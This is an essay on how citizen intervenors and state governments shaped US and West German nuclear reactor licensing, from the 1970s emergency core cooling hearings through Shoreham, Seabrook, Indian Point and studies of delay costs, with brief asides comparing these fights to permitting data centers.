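The dispute over emergency cooling was about the worst accident a reactor could have. Water carries heat away from the core, which holds the uranium fuel. If a large pipe breaks and the water escapes, the chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay keeps producing enough heat to melt the fuel. An emergency core cooling system has to flood the core again within a minute or so. By 1967 an AEC task force had acknowledged that if the system failed in a large reactor, molten fuel might breach the containment building. After that, protecting the public depended heavily on the emergency cooling.

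In late 1970, researchers at the AEC's test station in Idaho tested emergency cooling on an electrically heated model core 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. Steam pressure held back the incoming water, and about 90 percent of it ran out through the broken pipe without reaching the core. The model was too crude to prove that a real system would fail, but the computer programs that helped engineers design the real systems had predicted a different result.

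The AEC tried to keep the results quiet, even from the congressional committee that oversaw it, until the *Washington Post* reported them in May 1971. In June the agency issued "interim acceptance criteria" that every plant had to meet, without waiting for its task force to finish. Walker judges that the agency acted mainly for political reasons. It had more than fifty plant applications under review, and it wanted to reassure its licensing boards before opponents raised the issue with them.

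The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), a group based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, got involved through one plant. In the spring of 1971 Daniel Ford, a young economics graduate working at Harvard, noticed that the public had 30 days to request a hearing on the Pilgrim reactor in Plymouth, Massachusetts. UCS filed its petition hours before the deadline. It then learned about the Idaho tests from a Chicago group that was backing interventions around Lake Michigan. This history comes from *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, a sympathetic 1974 account by the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel. UCS's first report, in July 1971, contained no new data, but it explained the danger in terms that television reporters could use, and two networks covered it the evening it was released.

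Intervenors found it hard to press the point in a single plant's hearing. A utility could answer that its reactor met the interim criteria, as Boston Edison did at Pilgrim. In one case that autumn, a licensing board rejected 17 of 31 safety contentions and set aside about ten more because they challenged the AEC's rules. But some boards had doubts about those rules. An NRC transcript records that the intervenors' lawyer at Indian Point 2 brought in Ford to help question witnesses. In December 1971 the board there said it did not have enough information to grant a licence. The AEC had already announced in late November that it would hold one national hearing on the criteria, which would spare it from repeating the fight at each plant.

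The hearing opened in January 1972. Four reactor manufacturers and a consortium of eighteen utilities faced a coalition of sixty citizens' groups, with UCS as its technical arm, according to Ford and Kendall (1974). Henry Kendall, an MIT physicist, did most of the coalition's technical analysis. The AEC's regulatory staff took part to defend the criteria. The AEC would not let the coalition subpoena documents or witnesses, although intervenors in local hearings had that right. But when the coalition threatened to sue under the Freedom of Information Act, the agency released most of the staff memos that Cherry, now one of the coalition's lawyers, had asked for.

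The memos and the cross-examination showed that many of the AEC's own specialists did not trust the criteria:

- Morris Rosen, who headed the AEC branch that assessed how reactor systems perform, had written with a deputy, Robert Colmar, in June 1971 that nobody could predict emergency cooling well enough to base licences on it. On the stand Colmar called the criteria "a triumph of hope over reason".
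- Norman Lauben, a member of the task force behind the criteria, raised a hand when Cherry asked who could not support the official testimony. Lauben explained that if one variable were 20 percent lower, a difference within the uncertainty of measurement, a cooling system that met the criteria might not prevent a meltdown. The task force's chairman disagreed, but conceded that Lauben understood the question better.
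- P. L. Rittenhouse, a metallurgist at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, had found that fuel rods could swell and rupture at temperatures hundreds of degrees below the AEC's limit. The agency had then stopped funding the experiments. Asked who else had doubts, Rittenhouse read out a list of 28 names.

The coalition received more documents by post in unmarked envelopes. An AEC lawyer accidentally handed Ford a list of tips for witnesses that included "Never disagree with established policy." When a lawyer for Westinghouse asked whether anyone knew more than UCS did, Kendall replied that the laboratory experts did, but "they are not heard". Some experts suffered for speaking out. The AEC moved Rosen to an advisory post. J. Curtis Haire, who managed nuclear safety work for the AEC's Idaho contractor, lost that job after agreeing under oath that AEC officials were inhibiting open discussion of safety,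 although officials denied any reprisal. Opponents at a zoning hearing on a data center rarely get comparable access to a company's engineers and files.

The Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory staff proposed tighter criteria in April 1973, and the commissioners essentially adopted them on December 28. The staff's *Concluding Statement of Position of the Regulatory Staff* (1973) based the lower temperature limit on hearing evidence about when cladding, the metal tube around the fuel, turns brittle. The main limits are still in force (eCFR).

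| Requirement after a loss of coolant | Interim criteria, June 1971 | Final rule, published January 1974 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak cladding temperature | 2,300°F | 2,200°F |
| Oxidation at the worst point of the cladding | No numerical limit | 17 percent of the cladding's thickness |
| Share of all cladding that may react with water or steam | 1 percent | 1 percent |
| Calculations | AEC guidance for each manufacturer's computer programs | A longer, binding list of cautious assumptions |

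Even a small change in the temperature limit matters, because zirconium, the main metal in the cladding, reacts with steam faster as it gets hotter, and the reaction gives off heat. The oxidation limit matters as much, because cladding can become brittle at lower temperatures if it stays hot for long enough. Most of the manufacturers had argued that even the interim criteria were too strict, but Kendall called the changes largely "cosmetic" because nobody had yet tested a full-scale system. The staff thought some reactors might have to cut their power by up to 20 percent until their owners improved the cooling systems, but others doubted that any would.

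Later experiments showed that the calculations the Nuclear Regulatory Commission required overstated the danger. In *Emergency Core Cooling Systems; Revisions to Acceptance Criteria* (1988), the commission let utilities use more realistic calculations but kept the 2,200-degree limit. *Review of ECCS Acceptance Criteria and Experimental Basis Evolution*, a 2026 paper from Idaho National Laboratory, describes how the criteria still shape the testing of new fuels.

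Intervenors also lost leverage when the dispute moved from single plants to a general rule. In the autumn of 1972, before the national hearing ended, the AEC told its local boards to disregard emergency cooling and license seventeen new plants. Kendall concluded that the agency had held the national hearing mainly to get the issue out of the local ones. The new rule also did not help opponents shut down existing plants. In 1975 a federal appeals court upheld the AEC's refusal to close twenty plants or cut their power, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975).

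Some tightening would have happened without UCS. The AEC ran the Idaho tests, and it wrote the interim criteria before UCS published anything. Its staff expected to revise the criteria as research came in. But Rosen and Colmar had already made their case inside the agency and lost, so the hearing probably brought the stricter limits sooner. In May 1973 the AEC's new chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, also took safety research on ordinary reactors away from Milton Shaw, who had cut it back and had testified badly at the hearing. Senator Howard Baker had proposed the same change a year earlier and failed. Primack and von Hippel credit the change partly to new leadership and partly to pressure from the intervenors and their allies.

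### Diablo Canyon and the fault offshore

Pacific Gas and Electric was already building the Diablo Canyon plant on the California coast when the Hosgri fault, an active fault about four and a half miles offshore, became known. In their *Joint Intervenors' Brief in Support of Exceptions*, opponents called earthquake protection the central safety issue in the case. They wanted the NRC to refuse an operating licence unless the utility could show that the plant would survive a large earthquake on the fault.

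According to an NRC order that recounts the history, the discovery of the fault "spurred extensive reanalysis and modifications" of the plant's design. The licensing board then examined the plant's seismic safety in a contested hearing and ruled for the utility, and an appeal board upheld the ruling. The intervenors had not discovered the fault, and NRC staff would almost certainly have demanded a new analysis without them, since a reactor has to withstand the earthquakes that its site could produce. The hearing made the utility and the staff defend that analysis against hostile questions, which may have made it more careful, but it is hard to identify a particular brace or wall that the utility added because of the intervenors.

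Hirsch (2014), a lecturer in nuclear policy who led an advocacy group, argued that the NRC relaxed its rules and accepted smaller safety margins each time someone found a new earthquake fault near Diablo Canyon. On that view, the NRC was lenient because so much money had already been spent on the plant. The owner later agreed to close the plant, then reversed that decision.

### Byron: a licence refused

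At Byron, about seventeen miles from Rockford, Illinois, intervenors questioned whether Commonwealth Edison had built the plant as designed, whereas Diablo Canyon's opponents questioned the design itself. Nuclear builders must run a quality assurance program, which uses inspections and records to show whether welds, cables and supports match the approved plans. If the inspectors are unqualified, the records prove little, and much of the work is hard to check again because it is by then behind concrete.

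On January 13, 1984, the licensing board denied the Byron nuclear plant an operating licence. The company had won on seven of the eight disputed issues but had not met its burden of proof on quality assurance, according to the *Proposed Supplemental Initial Decision*, a draft ruling that one of the parties later submitted. The board's doubts went back to an inspection in which NRC staff had questioned the qualifications of a contractor's inspectors. In a statement on file with the NRC, the Rockford League of Women Voters, an intervenor, told the board that its lawyer, Jane Whicher, had exposed serious deficiencies that nobody would otherwise have litigated. The League had an interest in praising its own lawyer, but the board did rule in its favour.

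Commonwealth Edison had a program to reinspect the work of the inspectors in question. An NRC appeal board agreed that the record did not yet justify a licence and sent the case back to the licensing board to hear evidence on the program's results. After that second hearing, the licensing board lifted its refusal and authorized a licence later in 1984.

The episode probably changed the evidence about the plant's safety more than it changed the plant itself. In July 1984, an NRC assessment raised Byron's quality assurance rating from Category 3 to Category 2. But the assessment covered January 1983 to April 1984, mostly before the license refusal, so the improvement may reflect pressure from the staff or the company's preparation for the hearings. NRC staff had found the original fault, and the reinspection was a response to it. The intervenors ensured that someone outside the company and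 the staff examined the results before the reactor started.

### Comanche Peak: a seat inside the plant

The Citizens Association for Sound Energy (CASE), a small Dallas group led by Juanita Ellis, a former church secretary, opposed the Comanche Peak plant from 1974 to 1988. CASE argued that the plant's design and construction were unsafe, citing accounts from workers who had seen the problems. The licensing board kept the case open for years, during which the utility, TU Electric, replaced senior managers and reworked the plant.

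Comanche Peak ended up with more safety-related modifications than any other US nuclear plant, according to Texas Monthly's *Power Switch*, and its cost rose from $779 million to more than $11 billion. Repairs accounted for only part of that increase, and opposition to the plant accounted for even less.

In July 1988 CASE withdrew its opposition, which ended the hearings and let the utility avoid a final one. Jeff Posey reported in *D Magazine* that the utility agreed to pay CASE $4.5 million for almost a decade of expenses. Ellis and CASE's lawyer, Billie Garde, would join the nine-member Operations Review Committee, which oversees safety at the plant. They would serve for five years, or until a year after the second reactor began commercial operation, according to the Texas Observer's *Critical Compromise* (1989).

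Ellis said that a letter in the settlement offer mattered most. William Counsil, who had come in to run the utility's nuclear operations, wrote in it that CASE had revealed design deficiencies that the company, the NRC and outside experts had all failed to recognize fully. He called the plant "a better, safer plant than before", according to the Texas Observer. The company had reason to flatter CASE to close the deal, but it also had reason not to admit in writing that it had missed serious faults. The letter is the best evidence in any of the five cases that intervenors found problems that others would have left in place.

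CASE used its new position in November 1989, when it asked the NRC to look independently into deficiencies in materials from one of the plant's suppliers after disagreeing with the utility about how to document them. The NRC answered both sides in June 1990. An NRC transcript shows that Garde also spoke for CASE when the commissioners met to discuss the plant's first reactor.

Other activists saw the deal as a surrender. The Nation's *The Co-opting of CASE* (1989) argued that it replaced the licensing board that had been watching the plant with seats on a committee that the company controlled. The magazine put the secret payment at $10 million, a higher figure that probably includes the settlements the utility reached with whistleblowers at the same time. *Senate panel to study Comanche Peak pacts* (Korosec, 1989) reported Senator John Breaux's concern that these settlements appeared to restrict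 former workers from giving the NRC information. A settlement can therefore give outsiders lasting access to a site while removing the witnesses and the public forum that made the outsiders effective.

### How much credit do intervenors deserve?

In a 1974 case about the River Bend plant in Louisiana, an AEC appeal board credited intervenors with being the first to raise many of the substantial safety and environmental issues that boards had examined. The appeal board regularly reviewed contested cases and knew the record well. But the intervenors who first raised an issue in a hearing were not always the first to notice it. AEC specialists had seen the core cooling problem before UCS became a party, and agency inspectors had already seen the problems at Byron.

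In March 1974, Steven Ebbin and Raphael Kasper of George Washington University published a less flattering study. The National Science Foundation funded it, and the researchers interviewed more than 100 people and spent 48 days at hearings, according to Duffey's review, *Citizens Groups and the Nuclear Power Controversy*, in a nuclear engineering journal. They sharply criticized the hearings, which usually opened after the AEC staff and the utility had worked out their differences in private, so citizens were attacking a settled design. The study came too early to judge the effects of the new cooling rule and long before Byron or Comanche Peak, but its criticism fits most of the record, since a board might hear a good argument and still license the plant.

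Supporters of nuclear power also believed that intervenors had influence, and resented it. Cohen (1979), a doctoral thesis on public participation in licensing, described their complaint that the NRC had set needlessly strict standards in response to uninformed criticism. The 1988 revision of the core cooling rule gives the complaint some support. But the critics in that dispute were well informed, mostly by the AEC's own researchers, and Walker faults the agency for trying to calm the public before it had resolved the technical questions. Walker also thinks the controversy obscured how unlikely the accident was and how much emergency cooling had improved since 1966.

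Money limited how often this could happen. Ford could attend the core cooling hearing day after day, but Kendall and the other scientists had to teach. In November 1974 the AEC tentatively concluded that it had the power to help needy intervenors, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Agency Funding of Indigent Public Interest Intervenors in Administrative Proceedings*. The NRC later decided against it. The government's chief auditor had advised that the NRC could pay participants if it could not make a required decision without them, as Environmental Law Reporter explains, but a regulator is unlikely to admit that it needs such help. CASE had to give up its case to recover its costs from the utility.

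Intervenors' opportunities have also narrowed since the NRC tightened its test for contentions in 1989. When three groups challenged the renewal of Diablo Canyon's licences, the licensing board found none of their three contentions admissible, according to the NRC. In July 2025 the commissioners declined to review the rejection of a separate petition about earthquakes, according to the groups' letter of complaint to the NRC. At Palisades, where intervenors once won cooling towers by delaying a finished plant, a licensing board rejected every contention against the new owner's plan to restart the reactor, according to Beyond Nuclear's *Palisades ASLB Rejects All Environmental, Safety, & Health Contentions; Watchdogs Vow Appeal*.

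## How did opponents delay or end nuclear projects?

Opponents seldom ended a nuclear project by persuading a licensing board to refuse it. They did better when they got a court or a government to withhold something else the owner needed, such as an environmental review, an evacuation plan or a state water certificate. In most of the cases below, rising costs, bad construction or cheaper competitors had already weakened the project, so opponents often determined how it ended without having caused most of its problems.

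| Plant | What opponents used | Deciding event | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calvert Cliffs, Maryland | A lawsuit over environmental review | Court ruling, July 1971 | Licensing slowed nationwide; the plant opened in 1975 |
| Zimmer, Ohio | Evidence of bad construction | Federal stop-work order, November 1982 | Owners converted it to coal |
| Shoreham, New York | County and state refusal to plan an evacuation | Settlement, February 1989 | Closed before commercial operation |
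| Seabrook, New Hampshire | Massachusetts's refusal to plan an evacuation | Federal licence, March 1990 | One of two reactors opened, after the main owner's bankruptcy |
| Kalkar, West Germany | State refusal of the last permit | Federal withdrawal, March 1991 | Never ran |
| Indian Point, New York | State refusal of a water certificate | Closure agreement, January 2017 | Shut in 2020 and 2021 |
| Oyster Creek, New Jersey | State demand for cooling towers | Closure agreement, December 2010 | Shut in 2018 |

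### Calvert Cliffs: one ruling, many licences

The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect on January 1, 1970, requires federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their decisions. The AEC wrote rules that limited this duty. It would rely on other agencies' findings about effects other than radiation. Its licensing boards would consider environmental issues only if a party raised them, and not at all in cases that began before March 1971. If a plant already had a construction permit, the AEC would do no further environmental review until the owner applied for an operating license. The agency had an overloaded staff and feared that wider reviews would slow licensing.

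Environmental groups challenged four Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) rules in a case over Calvert Cliffs, a plant under construction on Chesapeake Bay. On July 23, 1971, the federal appeals court in Washington told the AEC to revise all four. The judges wrote in *Calvert Cliffs' Coord. Com. v. United States A. E. Com'n* (1971) that the agency could not "sit back, like an umpire" and let others argue, but had to weigh environmental costs itself at every stage. Because the ruling applied to the AEC's general rules, it affected every pending application. A 1971 article in *Resources* reported 65 applications, covering 97 reactors.

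The licensing pause lasted 17 months and ended in May 1972, according to Davis (2019), in *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 5*. Davis, a consultant to the American Nuclear Society, blames the Calvert Cliffs case for all of it. But by those dates the pause began around the start of 1971, more than half a year before the ruling, so the ruling can explain only about the last ten months. The AEC called the new environmental duties "a principal factor", which allows for other causes. Its report for 1971, quoted in ANS Nuclear Cafe's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 3*, describes a licensing burden that was already growing because utilities had ordered so many plants between 1965 and 1968. The dispute over emergency core cooling was also at its height in spring 1972.

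Walker argues that the AEC made its own delay worse, because full compliance from the start would have caused less disruption than the court's order did. The Army Corps of Engineers, which also existed to build things, had accepted the new law much more readily. After the ruling, the AEC's head of regulation hoped to limit delays to six months by adding 60 technical staff, but others expected delays of up to a year.

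The AEC did not appeal, and within six weeks it published new rules that gave opponents a much broader review. Applicants now had to compare a plant's environmental costs with its benefits and discuss the consequences of possible accidents, which the AEC sorted into nine classes. They could leave out class nine, the accidents worse than the plant's design allowed for, because the agency considered them too improbable, although many opponents feared these accidents most.

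Construction mostly continued. Resources reported that in November 1971 the AEC let work at Calvert Cliffs continue during the review, partly because stopping would have been so expensive. Architect-engineering firms and the AEC had expected reviews to add two years to each project, but by 1973 the average for a construction permit was under ten months. At the end of that year the country had 199 nuclear plants running, under construction or on order, and it is hard to name one that the ruling ended. The two Calvert Cliffs reactors began commercial operation in 1975 and 1977.

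### Zimmer: faults that cost too much to repair

The owners of Byron and Comanche Peak spent heavily to satisfy regulators about the plants' construction, then ran them. Cincinnati Gas & Electric and its two partners gave up on Zimmer, on the Ohio River, when, by their account, it was about 97 percent complete.

In late 1979 the company hired a private detective, Thomas Applegate, to catch workers cheating on their time cards. Applegate came across evidence of defective pipe welds and took it to the NRC, whose first investigation largely dismissed it. The Government Accountability Project, which represents whistleblowers, pressed the agency to look again. This time investigators found that the quality assurance program had broken down. The NRC fined the company $200,000 in November 1981 and a year later ordered it to stop all safety-related construction.

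By then the owners had spent around $1.7 billion, against an original estimate of $240 million. New estimates put the total cost at around $3 billion, and nobody could promise that the NRC would accept the repairs. In January 1984 the owners announced that they would convert Zimmer to coal. The converted plant opened in 1991 and burned coal until 2022.

The company and its contractors caused the faults, and slower growth in electricity demand made it easier to abandon the reactor. Applegate and the whistleblowers' group exposed the faults, or at least forced the NRC to take them seriously. If they had accepted the first investigation, Zimmer might well have received an operating licence with the bad records still in its files.

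### Shoreham: a county that would not plan

The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) announced in April 1965 that it would build a reactor at Shoreham, on Long Island's north shore, for $65 million to $75 million. The New York State Comptroller's *Long Island Power Authority Staff Study* (1996) puts the estimate at $217 million in 1969, after LILCO enlarged the design, and $560 million in 1973, when construction began. By 1979 it was $1.5 billion, according to Molloy University's local history *L.I. How Did We Get Here?* All of that growth came before the county's refusal.

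In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its cooling water, and about half its core melted. Very little radiation escaped, but officials gave conflicting accounts of the danger, and about 144,000 people left the area over five days. Congress then pressed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to improve emergency planning. The NRC required every utility to work with state and local police, fire and civil defense authorities on a plan for evacuating people within ten miles of its plant. According to the NRC's short history, the agency could not make those authorities take part, so it wrote the rule on the assumption that they would.

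Suffolk County refused to carry out an emergency plan for the Shoreham nuclear plant. On February 17, 1983, its legislature voted 15 to 1 that nobody could safely evacuate the surrounding area in an accident, Newsday recounts. It rejected the draft plan prepared by the county's own planners and resolved not to carry out any other. The same day, Governor Mario Cuomo directed the state's disaster commission not to send the federal government any off-site plan for the plant (Cuomo 1983, *Statement by Governor Mario M. Cuomo*). Shoreham's supporters objected that the emergency planning rule concerned a ten-mile zone and didn't require evacuating all of Long Island.

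LILCO wrote its own emergency plan and continued with the project. Its backup diesel generators failed during tests in 1983, which would have delayed the plant whatever the county did. In July 1985 a federal appeals court refused to block a low-power licence, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Cuomo v. NRC* (1985), and the NRC allowed LILCO to run the reactor at up to 5 percent of capacity. The low-power tests that summer contaminated the plant, so anyone who closed it would have to dismantle a radioactive reactor. LILCO's managers told the state comptroller's staff that they had thought a full licence was likely and further delay would be expensive.

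The NRC also needed to see the emergency plan tested. *Shoreham Nuclear Plant* (Roberts, 1986), a memo by a White House lawyer, says federal officials would stand in for the state and local officials who refused to take part. The county responded by making it a crime to play the part of its officials in such a drill. LILCO and the federal government sued to stop the county from enforcing the law, according to Environmental Law Reporter (1986), and the drill went ahead in February 1986.

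The accident at Chernobyl two months later made residents even more afraid of the plant. Many were already angry at LILCO over its rates and its slow repairs after Hurricane Gloria. In July 1986 New York created the Long Island Power Authority (LIPA), a public body that could take over LILCO, by eminent domain if necessary. The law barred LIPA from operating a nuclear plant in the area, according to the *Final Report on the Establishment of a Public Power Model* (2023) from a state legislative commission that studied LIPA's future.

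LILCO could not get the courts to overturn the refusal. In March 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that federal law did not preempt, or displace, the county's resolutions, because LILCO could still apply for its licence (Environmental Law Reporter, *Citizens for an Orderly Energy Policy, Inc. v. County of Suffolk*, 1987). The county had only declined to approve someone else's plan or provide staff for it, and had not set any standard for the reactor.

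A takeover threat ended the Shoreham project. LIPA made three offers for LILCO's shares in the spring of 1988, rising from $8.75 to $12 a share, and LILCO rejected each one. The state then prepared a $7.8 billion bid for the whole company and gave LILCO until midnight on May 25 to sell the plant, according to Time. They announced a deal 90 minutes after the deadline. LILCO would hand over Shoreham for $1 and never run it, and the state would let the company raise its rates by about 5 percent a year. "We have gotten everything we wanted," Cuomo said, according to the Los Angeles Times' *N.Y. A-Plant Is Abandoned Before Opening*.

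The parties renegotiated that first agreement and signed the final one in February 1989. In April the NRC, which had changed its rules to get around local refusals, voted 4 to 0 to license Shoreham at full power. The Los Angeles Times' *Shoreham Gets OK to Operate at Full Power* said the vote might prove symbolic, and it did, because LILCO's shareholders approved the closure in June. Contractors finished dismantling the reactor in 1994.

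### Who paid for Shoreham

LILCO put the cost of building and licensing the plant at $5.6 billion, including $2 billion in interest and other carrying costs. In 1985 the state's utility regulator decided that management's mistakes accounted for $1.4 billion of the total and made shareholders absorb it. Shareholders also missed five years of dividends, which LILCO valued at about $1 billion, though a tax deduction reduced their losses. Customers took on the remaining $4.2 billion, spread over 40 years. They also paid the costs of closing and owning the plant, which had reached $965 million by the mid-1990s. Only $181.5 million of that was for the decommissioning work.

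In 1994 the average household paid $424 for Shoreham, almost a third of its electric bill, according to the New York State Comptroller. LILCO's electricity cost 18 cents per kilowatt-hour that summer, the highest price in the country and nearly twice the national average. Customers accused the company of lying to get its rate increases, and LILCO settled a racketeering suit for $400 million, mostly in lower rates, as the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989) reported. LIPA bought LILCO's electric system in 1998 and took on or refinanced its debts. LIPA expected to finish paying for the purchase in 2026, according to Newsday.

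The opponents kept the plant from running, and the NRC would very probably have licensed it years earlier if the county had not refused to plan an evacuation. They also made a bad investment worse, because the finished plant had no revenue to cover interest of about $40 million a month, by the legislative commission's figures. But the project was already about 20 times over its first estimate before anyone refused to plan for an evacuation. LILCO blamed most of the overrun on changing federal requirements, and the state regulator held LILCO responsible for a quarter of the final cost.

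Long Island also turned out not to need the electricity soon. When LIPA proposed converting the site to natural gas in the early 1990s, LILCO argued that the island would need no new capacity until at least 2005, and the State Energy Office agreed. That made it easier for the state to close a finished plant, even though customers were paying for it.

### Seabrook: delay without victory

Opponents had fought the Seabrook plant, on the New Hampshire coast, since the early 1970s. Its ten-mile emergency zone extended into Massachusetts. In 1977 police arrested more than 1,400 people who had occupied the site, but the occupation didn't stop the project. A disagreement between federal agencies halted construction for over half a year, when the EPA reopened the question of the plant's cooling system after the NRC had authorized the plant. The NRC described the affair as "a system strangling itself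 and the economy in red tape", according to an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

The owners of the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire had essentially finished its first reactor by 1986. That September, after Chernobyl, Governor Michael Dukakis of Massachusetts announced that his state would not take part in emergency planning, arguing that nobody could clear the crowded summer beaches in time. New Hampshire cooperated. The NRC eventually accepted a plan that the owners had written for the Massachusetts side and issued a full-power licence in March 1990, and the plant began commercial operation in August. Dukakis's refusal probably delayed the plant by a little over three years, though some of that time would have gone to testing anyway.

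Seabrook's lead owner, Public Service Company of New Hampshire, went bankrupt during the delay and lost its independence. It held about 36 percent of the plant and had borrowed heavily to pay for it. A 1979 state law barred utilities from charging customers for a plant before it produced electricity. The law resulted from the 1978 election, in which Hugh Gallen won the governorship by campaigning against such charges. The state's supreme court upheld the law on January 26, 1988, and the company filed for bankruptcy two days later.

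While Massachusetts kept the plant from opening, the company earned nothing from it, because New Hampshire law barred the company from charging customers for a plant that wasn't running. The size of the company's debt had other causes, including a decade of high interest rates, design changes and slow work. The owners had planned two reactors for just under $1 billion and ended up with one for about $6.5 billion. They stopped building the second reactor in 1984, two years before Dukakis refused to plan for an evacuation. Northeast Utilities, a larger company, took over the bankrupt utility in 1992, and customers paid for the rescue through a series of rate increases.

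### Kalkar: a permit that came to nothing

West German states licensed reactors on behalf of the federal government, so a state could obstruct a project through licensing as well as by withholding its police. The project at Kalkar, near the Dutch border, was a fast breeder, a type of reactor that produces more plutonium fuel than it uses. Construction began in 1973 with money from West Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands.

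A local farmer, Josef Maas, challenged the licence in court, and tens of thousands of people demonstrated against the plant in 1977. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld the underlying law in 1978. It reasoned that parliament could accept the small risk left after engineers take every precaution that science and technology allow. The builders finished the plant in the mid-1980s for about 7 billion marks.

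By then the Social Democrats, who governed the state of North Rhine-Westphalia, had turned against breeder reactors, and after Chernobyl the state refused to issue the last permit, which the operator needed to load fuel. The federal government ordered it to continue the licensing process. In May 1990 the Constitutional Court ruled that the federal government had the right to give that order. Ten months later the federal research minister announced the end of the project anyway.

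The win in court came too late to save the plant. Keeping it ready while it sat idle cost around 100 million marks a year, and neither the government nor the companies wanted to go on paying. The original reason for building a breeder had also disappeared. Planners in the 1960s expected nuclear power to grow so fast that uranium would become scarce, but growth slowed and uranium stayed cheap. The state's refusal kept the plant shut while its supporters lost interest.

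### Water permits at Indian Point and Oyster Creek

Opponents could also challenge plants that were already running, because old plants need new permits. ANS Nuclear Cafe's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 8* explains that a 1970 law required applicants for federal licences to get a certificate from a state or federal agency that they would meet water standards. The Clean Water Act of 1972 kept this requirement, which also applies when an owner wants to extend a licence. A state could therefore refuse to certify a reactor's cooling water even though it could not regulate the reactor's radiation.

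The two working reactors at Indian Point, on the Hudson River north of New York City, could draw about 2.5 billion gallons of river water a day. Their licences were due to expire in 2013 and 2015, and the owner, Entergy, asked the NRC for 20 more years. In April 2010 New York's environmental agency refused the water quality certificate that renewal required, mainly because the intakes killed huge numbers of fish, eggs and larvae. The state wanted cooling towers, but Entergy said they would cost more than $1 billion and offered finer intake screens instead.

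Indian Point kept running for years past its original license dates while Entergy appealed the refusal, because federal rules let a plant operate while the NRC considers a renewal. In January 2017, according to the Shelter Island Reporter's *The battle of Indian Point*, Entergy agreed with the state and the environmental group Riverkeeper to shut one reactor by April 2020 and the other by April 2021. In return, the state dropped its objections to renewal for the remaining years. Both reactors closed on schedule.

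Governor Andrew Cuomo, whose father had closed Shoreham, called Indian Point a "ticking time bomb" when announcing the agreement. The state's formal objection had been largely about fish, but the governor was worried about an accident near New York City. Using a data center's water or air permit to address AI risk would be a similar approach.

Entergy said it was closing Indian Point mainly for financial reasons. By its account, cheap natural gas had cut wholesale power prices by about 45 percent in ten years, and it had spent more than $200 million on the renewal application. The company was also leaving the business of selling nuclear power on the open market, and had already closed or sold plants in other states. Still, Indian Point was a large plant in a region with expensive electricity. The water dispute could have forced Entergy to build cooling towers, an expense that low power prices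 made harder to justify. Neither pressure alone would probably have closed the plant so soon.

The Oyster Creek nuclear plant in New Jersey started up in 1969, and in 2009 the NRC renewed its licence for 20 years. In January 2010 the state's environmental agency proposed a discharge permit that would require cooling towers to protect fish and other life in Barnegat Bay. Exelon, the owner, estimated the cost at more than $700 million and said it would close the plant before building them. In December the two sides agreed that Exelon would shut Oyster Creek by the end of 2019, ten years before its licence expired, and the state would not require the towers.

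So the state gave up the towers and allowed nine more years of the damage they were meant to prevent. Environmental groups that had campaigned for the towers objected to this. Exelon avoided a large investment that it had little prospect of earning back from a 636-megawatt reactor. It closed the plant in September 2018, 15 months before the agreement required, and blamed low power prices and rising maintenance costs as well as the towers.

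## How much of nuclear power's cost growth came from intervention?

Contested hearings probably added about 3 percent to the cost of the average US reactor in the 1970s, and about 10 percent where a well-funded group fought the plant. Both figures are small beside the overall increase, since the inflation-adjusted cost of building a reactor nearly tripled even before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Most of that growth seems to have come from safety rules that applied to every plant, poor management, expensive credit and weak demand for electricity. Intervenors helped bring about some of the rules, but nobody has measured how much of the rules' cost is due to intervention.

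### How much costs rose

Economists usually compare reactors by overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost if it were built in one night, with no interest during construction. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. Their US data include 48 reactors begun between 1967 and 1972 and finished before the Three Mile Island accident. Over those years the cost rose from $600–900 per kilowatt of capacity to about $1,800–2,500, in 2010 dollars. Reactors still under construction at the time of the accident had a median cost 2.8 times higher than the earlier group, and the most expensive reached nearly $11,000 per kilowatt.

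Construction also slowed. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* reports that US plants completed in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build, while many of those under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident took 13 to 17 years.

Costs were rising before opponents had organized. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs* quotes a report from the time that put the increase at 15 to 20 percent between March 1967 and March 1968, and attributed it to labor, materials, interest, longer schedules and evolving safety requirements. The most detailed statistical study of intervention is the economist Linda Cohen's thesis. Her sample includes seven new construction permits from that year, and no well-funded private group had contested any of them.

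### The cost of contested hearings

The Congressional Budget Office published *Delays in Nuclear Reactor Licensing and Construction* (Ehrlich 1979) in March 1979, the month of the Three Mile Island accident. Ehrlich examined 24 projects that had recently received construction permits and found that licensing had run an average of 10 months past the NRC's 21-month target. He assigned each delay to a cause using the NRC's case histories, and telephoned utilities and agency staff where those records lacked detail.

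Public participation accounted for about six months of delay on average, and unresolved technical questions, such as the reliability of emergency cooling, for about six more. These causes overlap, because an intervenor's objection could lengthen the staff's review. Ehrlich listed public participation as a cause of delay in only six of the 24 projects. The average therefore depends heavily on how one divides the overlapping causes, according to the study. Ehrlich estimated that cutting 18 months from licensing would reduce a reactor's capital cost by 9 percent. At that rate, six months of delay would add about 3 percent.

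Linda Cohen studied a larger sample of 116 reactors that utilities applied to build between 1966 and 1974. After adjusting for the year of application, she found that licensing took about 12 months longer in cases with a major intervenor, meaning an organized group with money and a lawyer. She then estimated that each extra month of licensing raised a plant's cost by a little under 1 percent, after adjusting for its size and the year of its permit, so 12 months added about 10 percent. Major intervenors took part in a third of the permit cases, so the average increase across all plants was about 3 percent, close to Ehrlich's figure.

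The two studies' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both relied on records of many of the same licensing cases. Only about a third of Cohen's plants were complete, and for the rest she had to use the utilities' own forecasts, which had usually been too low. Allowing for statistical error, her estimate of the cost premium for 12 months of delay ranges from 1 to 22 percent. William Mooz of the Rand Corporation, using similar data in 1978, concluded that licensing time was "probably not a significant determinant of plant costs".

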